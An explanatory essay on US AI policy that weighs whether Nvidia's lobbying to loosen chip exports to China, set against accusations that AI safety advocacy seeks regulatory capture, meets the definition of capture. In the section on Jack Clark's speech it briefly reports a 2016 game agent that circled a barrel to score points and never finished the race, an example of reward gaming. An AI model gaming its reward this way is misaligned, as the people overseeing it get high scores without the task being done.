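# Is Nvidia's chip-export lobbying, and not AI safety advocacy, the real regulatory capture?

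## Who accuses whom of regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry acts to turn regulation repeatedly away from the public interest and toward its own. In American AI policy, opposing camps accuse each other of it. Critics of AI safety advocates (the researchers, writers and groups who want rules against severe AI risks) say warnings of danger help the leading AI companies obtain rules that keep competitors out. Some people on the safety side reply that Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, is the one shaping policy for its own profit. Nvidia has pressed Washington to let it sell more of its chips to China.

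### Two kinds of capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its modern form in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, whereas a common view at the time was that governments regulate to protect the public. In his account, industries seek regulation because the state can give them things that no market will, such as subsidies or a ban on newcomers. Politicians supply these favours in return for votes and money. The public pays, but each person loses so little on any one rule that few bother to fight it.

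Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought people had come to use the word "capture" too loosely. They defined it as what happens when an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own, either in the text of the law or in how officials apply it. Neither lobbying alone nor a policy that merely pleases an industry meets this definition. Wei, Ezell and colleagues apply a similar definition to AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They accept that industry has a legitimate role in policymaking, and reserve the word for cases where industry "co-opts regulatory regimes to prioritize private over public welfare".

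Two kinds of capture matter here. In entry-barrier capture, established firms obtain rules that keep competitors out. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business and had not let in a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. In corrosive capture, an industry gets the rules that bind it weakened, removed or left unenforced. A well-known case is the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States. According to the blog essay *Regulatory Capture* (2026), a federal investigation after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and sometimes illegal payments from the companies it regulated, and that inspection reports were rubber stamps.

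Much of the quarrel over AI policy is between people who have different kinds of regulatory capture in mind. Entry-barrier capture usually increases regulation, so someone who fears it will distrust a new licensing agency. Someone who fears corrosive capture, which usually reduces regulation, will distrust a repeal.

### The charge against the safety side

The best-known version of the charge began with a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder and head of policy of Anthropic. Anthropic makes the Claude chatbot and is one of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. In the usual story, the light reveals only a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark wrote that with AI it reveals a real creature.

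Clark called himself "deeply afraid" and gave reasons. In a 2016 experiment at OpenAI, a program playing a boat-racing game scored points by circling through the same barrel over and over, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark saw the same problem in language models that pursue loosely specified goals. He also pointed out that AI systems had begun to write some of the code for their successors.

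The speech contained little policy. Clark wanted AI companies to listen to labour groups and religious leaders, among others, and wanted the public to force the companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving systems. He proposed no licence or new agency. A reader who suspects regulatory capture could still point to his remark that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and to his wish for a transparency regime to be in place before one came.

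David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg, 14 October 2025). The second accusation partly explains why the dispute was so heated, as Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) described the fight as being as much about state laws as about federal ones. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence that Anthropic had caused the states to act, though the company's lobbying spending had nearly tripled within a quarter, to $910,000.

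Sacks's October post names only Anthropic. The wider claim, that AI safety advocacy as a whole is a capture strategy, is older and vaguer. *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, quotes a version from mid-2025, when Sacks warned of an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex" and blamed billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took the core of the October attack to be the equally broad claim that the safety conversation is "a mere commercial tactic". The wider claim needs much more proof than the one about Anthropic, because a barrier to entry protects firms that sell AI models, and researchers and campaign groups usually sell none.

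Sacks alleges entry-barrier capture. He repeated the argument in August 2026, saying that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with, so startups and open-source developers drop out (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). The economic reasoning is standard, since testing a model or writing a safety plan costs roughly the same whatever the size of the firm, and the burden therefore falls hardest on small firms.

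The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, guessed that the dangerous-capability tests in recent safety bills might cost a large lab $25 million. That is 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion training run, but a quarter of the cost of a $100 million run, which could well put a startup out of business. However, the bills Alexander had in mind, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, put their duties on the biggest companies. If small firms are exempt, the cost of compliance does little to protect large labs from smaller competitors.

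Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made this defence himself. Kahn reports him saying that the company tries to design proposals that slow frontier labs and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has favoured exempt firms below a set revenue or training budget. Sacks still objected, writing that any "DMV for AI" would leave models waiting for approval. Kahn thinks regulation can favour large firms and still benefit the public. Restaurant chains cope with food-safety rules more easily than family restaurants, he argues, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off with the rules.

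Nvidia made the same charge before Sacks's October post. After Anthropic called for tighter limits on chip exports in spring 2025, Nvidia accused it of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", Fortune reported. Later that year, Congress considered requiring chipmakers to serve American buyers before Chinese ones, the idea behind the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia lobbied against the proposal as the work of "A.I. doomers", according to the news report *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China*.

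In July 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, returned to the theme in an interview with Axios, saying that some companies hoped for government help in "creating regulations to their advantage". He also dismissed talk of human extinction as "complete nonsense" and urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives. Axios's *Nvidia CEO to Washington* notes that he named no company, and that Nvidia supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI. His statement is milder than Sacks's, because he described what companies hoped for and did not say that any had got it.

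Both accusers had something at stake. Sacks came from a venture firm that backs AI startups, and Nvidia loses sales under the export rules that Anthropic supports. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, names the tactic of an industry alleging "regulatory capture" to defeat regulation. The accusers' interests are a fair reason to check the charge carefully, but it could still be true.

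### What Nvidia needs from the government

Export controls limit what American companies may sell abroad. Needham (2026) explains in *Sex, lies, and export controls* that they cover commercial goods that can also be used in weapons or human rights abuses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them for AI chips. A company must get a licence from BIS to ship a controlled chip, and BIS can refuse.

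The Biden administration imposed sweeping semiconductor controls in 2022. In December 2025 the Trump administration relaxed them for the H200, one of Nvidia's stronger chips, and BIS has since approved licences for China case by case, according to *Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Chips matter because an AI model's quality depends heavily on the computing power used to train it. Astral Codex Ten estimated in late 2025 that America had about ten times as much computing power as China. Supporters of sales argue that China will stay dependent on American technology if it can buy it. Rhodium Group doubts this in *Back to the Future*, because Beijing is working to end that dependence.

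Export controls restrict Nvidia, so if the company has captured chip policy, the capture is corrosive, meaning that it weakens regulation. Sacks accuses Anthropic of the opposite kind of capture, pushing for more regulation.

### The counter-charge in its authors' words

Within days of Sacks's post, safety writers began accusing Sacks and the investors around him, rather than Nvidia, of regulatory capture. Mowshowitz, in *AI #138 Part 2*, introduced Sacks's words as "lying and fearmongering in an ongoing attempt at regulatory capture". He also quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who said that associates of the investor Peter Thiel and executives from the venture firm a16z and the company Scale AI held the key AI posts in government, "from which lofty position they tell us about regulatory capture". Gizmodo likewise said Sacks appeared to benefit from the regulatory capture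 he complained about. Mowshowitz's post discusses chip exports in a separate passage, which backs the GAIN AI Act on grounds of national advantage.

Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten criticises Nvidia for what it calls "lobbying". The company, he wrote, "constantly lobbies to be allowed to sell its advanced chips to China", and the lobbying "has paid off" in repeated proposals to loosen the rules. He also repeated an accusation that Nvidia had tried to get officials who favour a hard line on China pushed out of government. His main argument is that chip exports could shrink the American lead far more than safety rules would. Safety rules might add one or two percent to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold lead to about 9.8. Large-scale chip exports could cut it to about two, according to projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. He called that "orders of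 magnitude worse than any safety regulation". The comparison is useful if the projections hold, but it measures damage to the American position and doesn't show who caused the policy.

Mowshowitz came closer to a capture argument in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*. He wrote that the planned sales were going ahead against the wishes of Congress and most of the executive branch, and that America was giving up its advantage "for 30 pieces of silver". A policy that most of the government opposes and one company wants looks like capture. But he added that the sales might not benefit Nvidia, which weakens that interpretation, since a captured policy should benefit the company that captured it. By April 2026 he was calling Huang's arguments "self-serving" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, where he also disclosed that he owned Nvidia shares.

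Many observers outside the safety camp describe Nvidia's influence in strong terms. Rhodium Group, a research firm, wrote in 2025 that the company had gone, for the time being, from "chief target to the chief influencer" of American technology controls. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reported that Huang had bypassed the bureaucracy by striking deals directly with the president. Transformer's *Not everyone's happy about Jensen Huang's direct line to Trump* (spring 2026) cites a Republican operative who said Huang and Sacks were increasingly clashing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The same article describes a burst of influencer posts against a bill that Huang and Sacks also opposed, but says no evidence ties Nvidia to the posts.

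Needham, writing in November 2026 after Huang's resignation, instead blamed a system in which the president alone decides who makes big money. If Huang simply persuaded the president, Nvidia bypassed the regulator, and whether that counts as regulatory capture depends on the definition.

Saying "Nvidia is the real regulatory capture" therefore goes further than Alexander did, or than Mowshowitz did in answering Sacks. It also conflates three claims that need different evidence.

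The most modest claim is that Nvidia's influence is also capture, which can be true even if everything Sacks says about Anthropic is true. Establishing it would require showing that Nvidia repeatedly got specific changes it sought, that the changes hurt the public interest, and that Nvidia's efforts caused them. Causation is difficult to show because a president may want chip sales for his own reasons, including trade bargaining with Beijing.

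A stronger claim is that Nvidia's lobbying is a larger case of regulatory capture than any on the safety side. Testing that claim requires comparing both sides on the same terms, including what each asked for, what each got, and who paid. Alexander's figures cover only part of who paid. In *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, Mowshowitz says that lobbying by the likes of a16z and Meta massively outspends "all worried people combined", but his examples do not include Nvidia.

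The boldest claim is that Nvidia is the real case and the charge against the safety side is false. Evidence about Nvidia cannot prove the second half, because both industries could have captured different sets of rules. Proving it would require evidence about who drafted the rules the safety side backed, whom those rules exempt and which companies gain from them. Mowshowitz cites Anthropic's record in calling the charge against the company "utterly laughable". He points out that Anthropic demanded a weaker version of SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill, and still did not endorse it. The only state bill he remembered Anthropic endorsing outright was SB 53, a transparency measure so modest that Sacks himself had praised it as a possible national model.

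## What did Nvidia ask of Washington, and what did it get?

Nvidia won most of its fights over export rules between January 2025 and October 2026. It earned little from its wins on China, because the Chinese government restricted purchases of the chips that Washington had agreed to let Nvidia export.

### The Diffusion Rule

A week before Joe Biden left office, his administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It extended chip controls from a limited set of countries to most of the world, to keep China from obtaining chips through third countries. The rule sorted countries into three groups, according to Goldman's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (2025). The United States and 18 close allies, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan, faced no limits. Existing restrictions remained in place for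 China, Russia and other countries already subject to them. The rest, including Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel, faced caps on the number of AI chips they could import, though a government could negotiate a higher cap with Washington.

The caps threatened a growing business for Nvidia, which was trying to sell to governments that wanted their own data centres, especially in the Gulf. On 13 January 2025, the day the rule was announced, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, Ned Finkle, published a blog post calling it "misguided" and "sweeping overreach". He complained that officials had drafted it in secret, praised the first Trump administration's record on AI and looked forward to a return to its policies. Goldman notes that Nvidia had mostly left such arguments to trade associations until then.

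Four months later the new administration dropped the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the head of BIS told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. The Commerce Department promised a formal notice and a replacement. In August 2026 Nvidia was still telling investors that the replacement was "forthcoming" and that its scope was uncertain.

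The rule's withdrawal gave Nvidia exactly what it had asked for, and nothing replaced the rule for more than a year. But Microsoft and Oracle had attacked the rule too, so its withdrawal is weaker evidence of Nvidia's influence than the decisions on China, where the company had more at stake than anyone else.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia's worst defeat came a month before that victory. It had designed the H20 chip to comply with the Biden administration's limits on exports to China, and analysts estimated that it shipped $12 billion worth there in 2024. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would now need an export licence. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. Huang had dined at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, days earlier, so access to the president was not enough to prevent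 the ban.

Nvidia announced a charge of $5.5 billion, and its shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading, as Lim reported in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban* (2025). The charge covered stock and parts on order for the H20, a chip the company could no longer sell. The final charge was $4.5 billion, according to Nvidia (2025). The same results give a sense of the sales the company stood to lose, since it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in that quarter alone.

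Huang spent the spring arguing that export controls had failed and were helping Chinese chipmakers. He met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licences would be granted. Officials began reviewing applications that month and, by Nvidia's account, issued the first licences in August.

The licence requirement stayed in force. The administration had changed only how it answered applications, which it could do without writing a new rule or asking Congress. It could reverse that change just as quickly, so Nvidia's position in China now depended on staying in the administration's favour.

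### The 15% deal

After Huang met Trump again in early August 2025, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for the licences. Trump later said that he had asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down. The television station KRDO called the deal "an unprecedented quid pro quo". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was soon presenting it as a model for other companies with sensitive technology to sell, according to Fortune (2025).

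Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in late August that the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s if geopolitical problems eased. On $2 billion of sales, the government would get $300 million and Nvidia would keep $1.7 billion before costs. Those costs would be unusually low because Nvidia had already written off much of its H20 stock. Selling the chips was therefore far better for the company than keeping them, even after the government's share.

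One of two legal objections to the deal is that the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, a ban the Supreme Court has read strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge on exports because the charge rose with the value of the cargo and not with the exporter's use of the port, which made it a tax rather than a fee for a service. The deal's 15% share of revenue also rises with the value of the goods sold.

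The other objection rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application.

A defender of the deal could answer that the companies agreed to pay. The constitutional ban also may not cover chips made in Taiwan and shipped straight to China, since they never leave an American state. The firms best placed to sue wanted the licences. But Nvidia warned investors that a government demand for a percentage could expose it to litigation and help competitors without such an arrangement.

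Nvidia cannot have paid the government much. Kress said on the August earnings call that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. KRDO reported that Nvidia could not ship H20s to China that quarter because the rules for the payment did not exist. A filing quoted by Capital Brief confirms that the company had sold nothing under the new licences by then. In its February 2026 annual report, Nvidia put its total revenue from licensed H20s at about $60 million. Fifteen percent of that is about $9 million, and it is unclear whether the government collected even that.

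By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. After members of Congress proposed requiring chipmakers to build in features such as location tracking, it publicly asked whether the H20 already contained hidden vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied it, but says the question put customers off. In September 2025 China's antitrust regulator also issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded chips, which American law had required it to do.

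### The GAIN AI Act

Nvidia also had to defend its sales to China against Congress. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers of advanced AI chips ahead of buyers in China and certain other countries. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its version of the NDAA, the annual defence policy bill.

Nvidia answered that its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of anything. It likened the bill to the Diffusion Rule, which it said was based on "doomer science fiction". In its securities filings, Nvidia objected that the bill would limit the administration's freedom to revise Biden-era rules and could let private parties overturn licensing decisions.

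The claim that nobody went without chips looks weaker a year later. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that demand exceeded what the company could make and that supply would remain a bottleneck through at least its 2028 fiscal year. Nvidia could still reply that the older chips it sells to China do not compete with its newer chips for all the same parts.

The bill's supporters had commercial interests of their own. Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic backed it, and all three need enormous numbers of AI chips. Giving American buyers priority would have helped them, whatever the rule's security purpose. Nvidia was opposing some of its largest customers, and both sides made national security arguments.

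The White House sided with Nvidia. Sacks lobbied senators against the bill. In early December, Huang met Trump and Republican senators in Washington and told reporters that the bill would do America more harm than the Diffusion Rule. Congressional negotiators left the bill out of the final NDAA that month.

### The H200

On 8 December 2025, a day after the text of the defence bill came out without the GAIN AI Act, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, so Nvidia had gained more than it lost in April. Huang had also pressed for sales of a chip from the newer Blackwell generation, but Trump reportedly turned him down that autumn after senior advisers objected. The December announcement still excluded Blackwell chips.

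BIS wrote the terms into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. As Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, describes it, the rule moved the H200 and a comparable AMD chip from a "presumption of denial" to case-by-case review. It also set conditions:

- The exporter must pay a 25% tariff.
- Sales to China may not exceed 50% of the volume sold to American customers.
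- An independent laboratory must test the chips.
- The seller must check who its customers are.

The volume cap resembles the bill Nvidia had just helped to defeat. Banks, who wrote that bill, argues that the new rule adopted its "core principles" (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). A cap tied to American sales does give domestic buyers some of the protection he wanted, though he also has reason to present a loss as a partial win.

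The tariff is also easier to defend in court than the 15% arrangement it replaced. Under the licences, chips bound for China must first enter the United States for inspection, and the 25% is due when they do. That makes it a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows. Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of this cost on to its customers.

The licences began in February 2026, according to Nvidia's filings, although Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) dates them to May. They covered small amounts for specific customers, and at first Nvidia did not know whether China would let the chips in. By the summer, Nvidia was reporting that Beijing had restricted the sales. It also reported that it had taken a $0.4 billion charge for unsold H200s and excess orders, and had since shipped a fraction of what the licences allowed.

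H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, or less than $890 million. Nvidia had won permission to sell a better chip than the H20, but its sales were less than a fifth of the $4.6 billion of H20s it sold in the quarter when the ban on that chip arrived. Kress said on the August 2026 call that the H200 shipments were lowering the company's profit margin, and she left data centre chip sales to China out of the forecast.

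Chinese buyers were turning to domestic suppliers. Mills cites a projection by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from about 40% in 2025 to about 8% by the end of 2026, with Huawei taking about half. Nvidia's total revenue still more than doubled from a year earlier, to $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

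The poor sales are weak evidence against Nvidia's influence in Washington, because a decision by China caused them. But they do limit how much the company gained, and how much harm the approval can have done so far, if the harm lies in Chinese developers getting more computing power.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Banks tried again in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act. On 14 July his office announced that the Senate's NDAA for fiscal 2027 would include it. The act would write into law, for 18 months, the existing ban on exporting the most advanced chips to "countries of concern". Before approving licences for less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access. It could not issue blanket approvals.

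H200 sales could continue under these terms, but Nvidia would lose the chance of Trump releasing Blackwell chips on his own authority, as he did with the H200. An earlier version of the bill set the ban at two years, according to *Tech* (2026), a press report that Banks's office reposted.

The announcement was premature in one respect, because the Senate had not yet voted on the act. It was part of the manager's amendment, a package of changes put forward by the senators in charge of a bill. Chow likewise reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) that the Senate was "set" to fold in the act and two related bills. One, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking on advanced chips, and the other, the MATCH Act, would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

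Senate Democrats blocked debate on the whole defence bill because they objected to its cost and to the war with Iran. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but in late September the Senate version was still stalled and likely to remain so until after the November elections.

There is less evidence that Nvidia lobbied against the AI OVERWATCH Act than against the GAIN AI Act. Mills cites a 29 September Politico report that Nvidia and AMD had asked the White House and senior Commerce officials to have the act and parts of the Chip Security Act removed or softened. Roll Call documents a broader industry campaign, in which the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Nvidia and AMD, wrote to congressional leaders in early September asking them to keep the Chip Security Act out of the NDAA. CBS News has since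 reported, in *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, that Nvidia's general counsel helped direct a similar effort at another trade group.

OpenAI and Google also belong to the council that wrote the September letter. Anthropic is the only major AI company that Roll Call names as staying out of the industry's campaign. So the frontier labs are not united against Nvidia on chip exports, and some belong to groups that lobby on its side.

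Huang's access to the president had itself become an issue. Chinese leader Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said Huang "should be nowhere near the negotiating table". According to Mills, Huang attended the state dinner for Xi, and the White House expected him a week later for a meeting on AI with Trump and the Speaker of the House.

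### Requests and results to October 2026

| Matter | What Nvidia wanted | What Washington did | Commercial result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule | Withdrawal | Dropped it in May 2025, with no replacement by August 2026 | No caps on sales to most of the world |
| H20 | Freedom to sell to China | Required a licence in April 2025, agreed in July to grant licences | $4.5 billion charge, then about $60 million in licensed sales |
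| Revenue-share deal | Licences for less than the 20% Trump first asked | Asked for 15%, with no regulation by late August 2025 | About $9 million due on the reported sales, payment unclear |
| GAIN AI Act | Defeat of the bill | Left it out of the NDAA in December 2025 | No duty to serve American buyers first, apart from the later H200 volume cap |
| H200 and Blackwell | Freedom to sell both to China | Allowed the H200 with a 25% tariff and a volume cap, refused Blackwell | $0.4 billion charge, sales under 1% of data centre revenue |
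| AI OVERWATCH Act | Removal or softening, according to Politico | No Senate vote before the November elections | None yet |

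## Does Nvidia's influence meet the definition of capture?

Nvidia's record fits part of the definition. The company repeatedly pressed for looser export rules and usually got them, but the public evidence does not establish that its pressure, rather than the president's own aims, decided the outcome. The most serious case against Nvidia concerns a gap in the rules that let Chinese companies rent, in other countries, chips they could not import. The government left that gap open for eighteen months after it dropped the Diffusion Rule.

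### What an accuser has to prove

Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture must give a defensible account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted deliberately and with enough influence to explain the change.

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence makes regulation less useful but the public still gains from it. American law still bars Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China, so the accusation against Nvidia makes most sense as one of weak capture.

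### Is selling chips to China against the public interest?

Nvidia's defenders say that the sales serve the country. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), written for the Senate Banking Committee, Huang argued that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, provided that American buyers get the most advanced chips first. The reasoning is that customers who have built their software around Nvidia's chips find it costly to switch, while customers who cannot buy them turn to Huawei. Export controls can also lead foreign firms to design American parts out of their products, which puts those products beyond the reach of later controls.

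Opponents answer that the chips give Chinese developers, and possibly the Chinese military, computing power they would otherwise lack. At the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang defended selling older-generation chips. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called that position "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Events since 2025 count somewhat against the dependence argument. Beijing restricted purchases of the chips that were supposed to keep China dependent, and Nvidia's market share there fell. A defender can reply that Beijing had already learned from earlier American bans not to rely on Nvidia. Both accounts are plausible, so someone alleging capture can't assume that the sales harmed the public.

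However, someone alleging capture can judge the decision by the government's own reasoning. In April 2025 officials restricted H20 exports because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Unless that risk had shrunk by July or the sales brought a larger benefit, granting licences moved policy away from the public interest as the government had described it.

### The H20 and the GAIN AI Act under the test

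The H20 reversal is a reasonable candidate for capture because policy changed in Nvidia's favour within days of Huang's July meeting with Trump. It is still unclear whether the meeting caused the change.

The defeat of the GAIN AI Act is a weaker example of capture, although Nvidia fought the bill openly. The bill never became law, and the House version of the defence bill had no similar provision, so leaving it out did not change existing policy. Blocking a rule can still count as capture under Wei and colleagues' broader definition, which covers any policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. But then the accuser has to show that the bill was good, and some critics with no evident stake in Nvidia's sales thought it was not.

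Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) objected to how the bill worked. A chipmaker seeking a licence would have had to offer the chips publicly to American buyers first. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and could not reasonably foresee the sale creating one in the next 12 months. The paper argued that foreign buyers would pay less because an American company could take the chips at the last minute, and that regulators could punish a chipmaker in hindsight if a shortage developed later. Brookings disclosed that its donors include Amazon and Microsoft, which both supported the bill, so the paper's argument ran against those donors' interests.

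The trade lawyer Thomas Howell made a similar case in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*. He called the bill protectionism because it would ration older chips that the government did not consider dangerous. He also argued, relying partly on Nvidia's assurances, that there was no shortage, which now looks wrong. The objections to the bill's mechanism don't depend on that claim, and they gave senators a respectable reason to oppose the bill without prompting from Nvidia.

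### How Nvidia tried to influence policy

Wei and colleagues list the kinds of industry influence to look for. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, of 40 to 60 minutes each, with AI policy experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. Each expert saw a table of ways industry can influence policy and picked the ones most relevant to AI.

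| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (deciding which issues and arguments officials attend to) | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management (controlling what officials learn) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

These numbers reflect what a small group of experts had noticed a year before Trump returned to office, and they are not evidence about Nvidia. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while a debate is ongoing. They also asked what regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals, which shows how hard it is to agree on the public interest.

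Advocacy is the best-documented channel in Nvidia's case. On 1 December 2026 CBS News reported that Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, had helped direct a nearly $10.5 million lobbying effort at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he is a longtime board member. The association funded the effort, which urged lawmakers to preserve the whole industry's ability to sell technology to China. CBS's sources also said that Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS. That is extraordinary access to a regulator, but how often they spoke is not evidence of what either man asked for or agreed to.

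Huang's status is also well documented. *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026) reports that Air Force One stopped in Alaska to pick him up on the way to Trump's Beijing visit in May 2026, and that he sat at the head table at September's state dinner for Xi.

Agenda-setting is harder to judge. Nvidia and the White House used nearly the same language about American technology winning worldwide. Sacks said that policymakers should ask what "maximizes our global market share" when considering each export control. Nvidia may have persuaded officials to take this view, or they may already have held it.

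There are only allegations of information management. Huang said for years that he had seen no evidence of chip smuggling into China, then told senators in December that he believed it was happening. Warren accused him of lying. Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. There is little known evidence of academic or media capture. Nobody has tied Nvidia to the influencer posts that Transformer described, and the donors Brookings disclosed were on the opposite side from Nvidia in the GAIN fight.

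### Other explanations for the decisions

A trade bargain could explain the H20 reversal without Nvidia's influence. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals needed for powerful magnets, and restricted exports of them in 2025. That July, Lutnick said the H20's return was part of a deal over magnets. Wright reports that Lutnick later justified not tightening the rules on Nvidia by saying that doing so could escalate the trade war. The same motive would also explain why the White House opposed the GAIN AI Act, since a president who bargains with chips wants to control the licences himself.

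The idea that Washington allowed H20 sales as part of a bargain over magnets has weaknesses. The H20 turned out to be an odd concession, because Beijing soon discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Bessent faced the same trade war, yet reportedly thought Lutnick too lenient. Still, the bargain is a serious alternative to capture, and both explanations could be true if Nvidia persuaded officials that offering its chips would concede little.

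The belief that chip sales keep China dependent fits the pattern of decisions fairly well. It would lead officials to allow sales of older chips but hold back the best ones, and they allowed the H200 but refused Blackwell. Nvidia had wanted to sell both. But Huang was the most prominent advocate of this belief, so an official who acted on it sincerely may still have got it from him.

Government revenue is a weaker explanation for the approvals. Trump demanded a share of H20 sales after the July decision to grant licences. The government announced its 25% share of H200 sales together with the approval, so money could have played a part in that decision. Lincicome (2026), in *The True Scandal of the Nvidia Saga*, estimated from trade data that the chip payments had raised at most $333 million through September 2026, which he calls "neither chump change nor a fiscal gamechanger".

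Officials may also have had their own money at stake. Lincicome, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, writes that Trump invested heavily in Nvidia a week before the administration loosened the H200 rules, and that his stake may have exceeded $60 million by the end of August 2026. He also cites reports that Lutnick's family and former firm had large investments in Nvidia and in Southeast Asian data centres that use its chips. He says it remains to be seen whether these investments are connected to the decisions. If they are, the problem would be self-dealing by officials, which can produce the same policies as capture without any action by the industry.

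### Megaspeed and the rented chips

The licences for the H20 and H200 involved few chips compared with the trade through other countries. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

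According to Grunewald (2026), *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from 2023 to November 2025. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences by November 2026. Megaspeed alone had therefore bought more than three times as many chips as had entered China under the policy that Congress and Nvidia had fought over.

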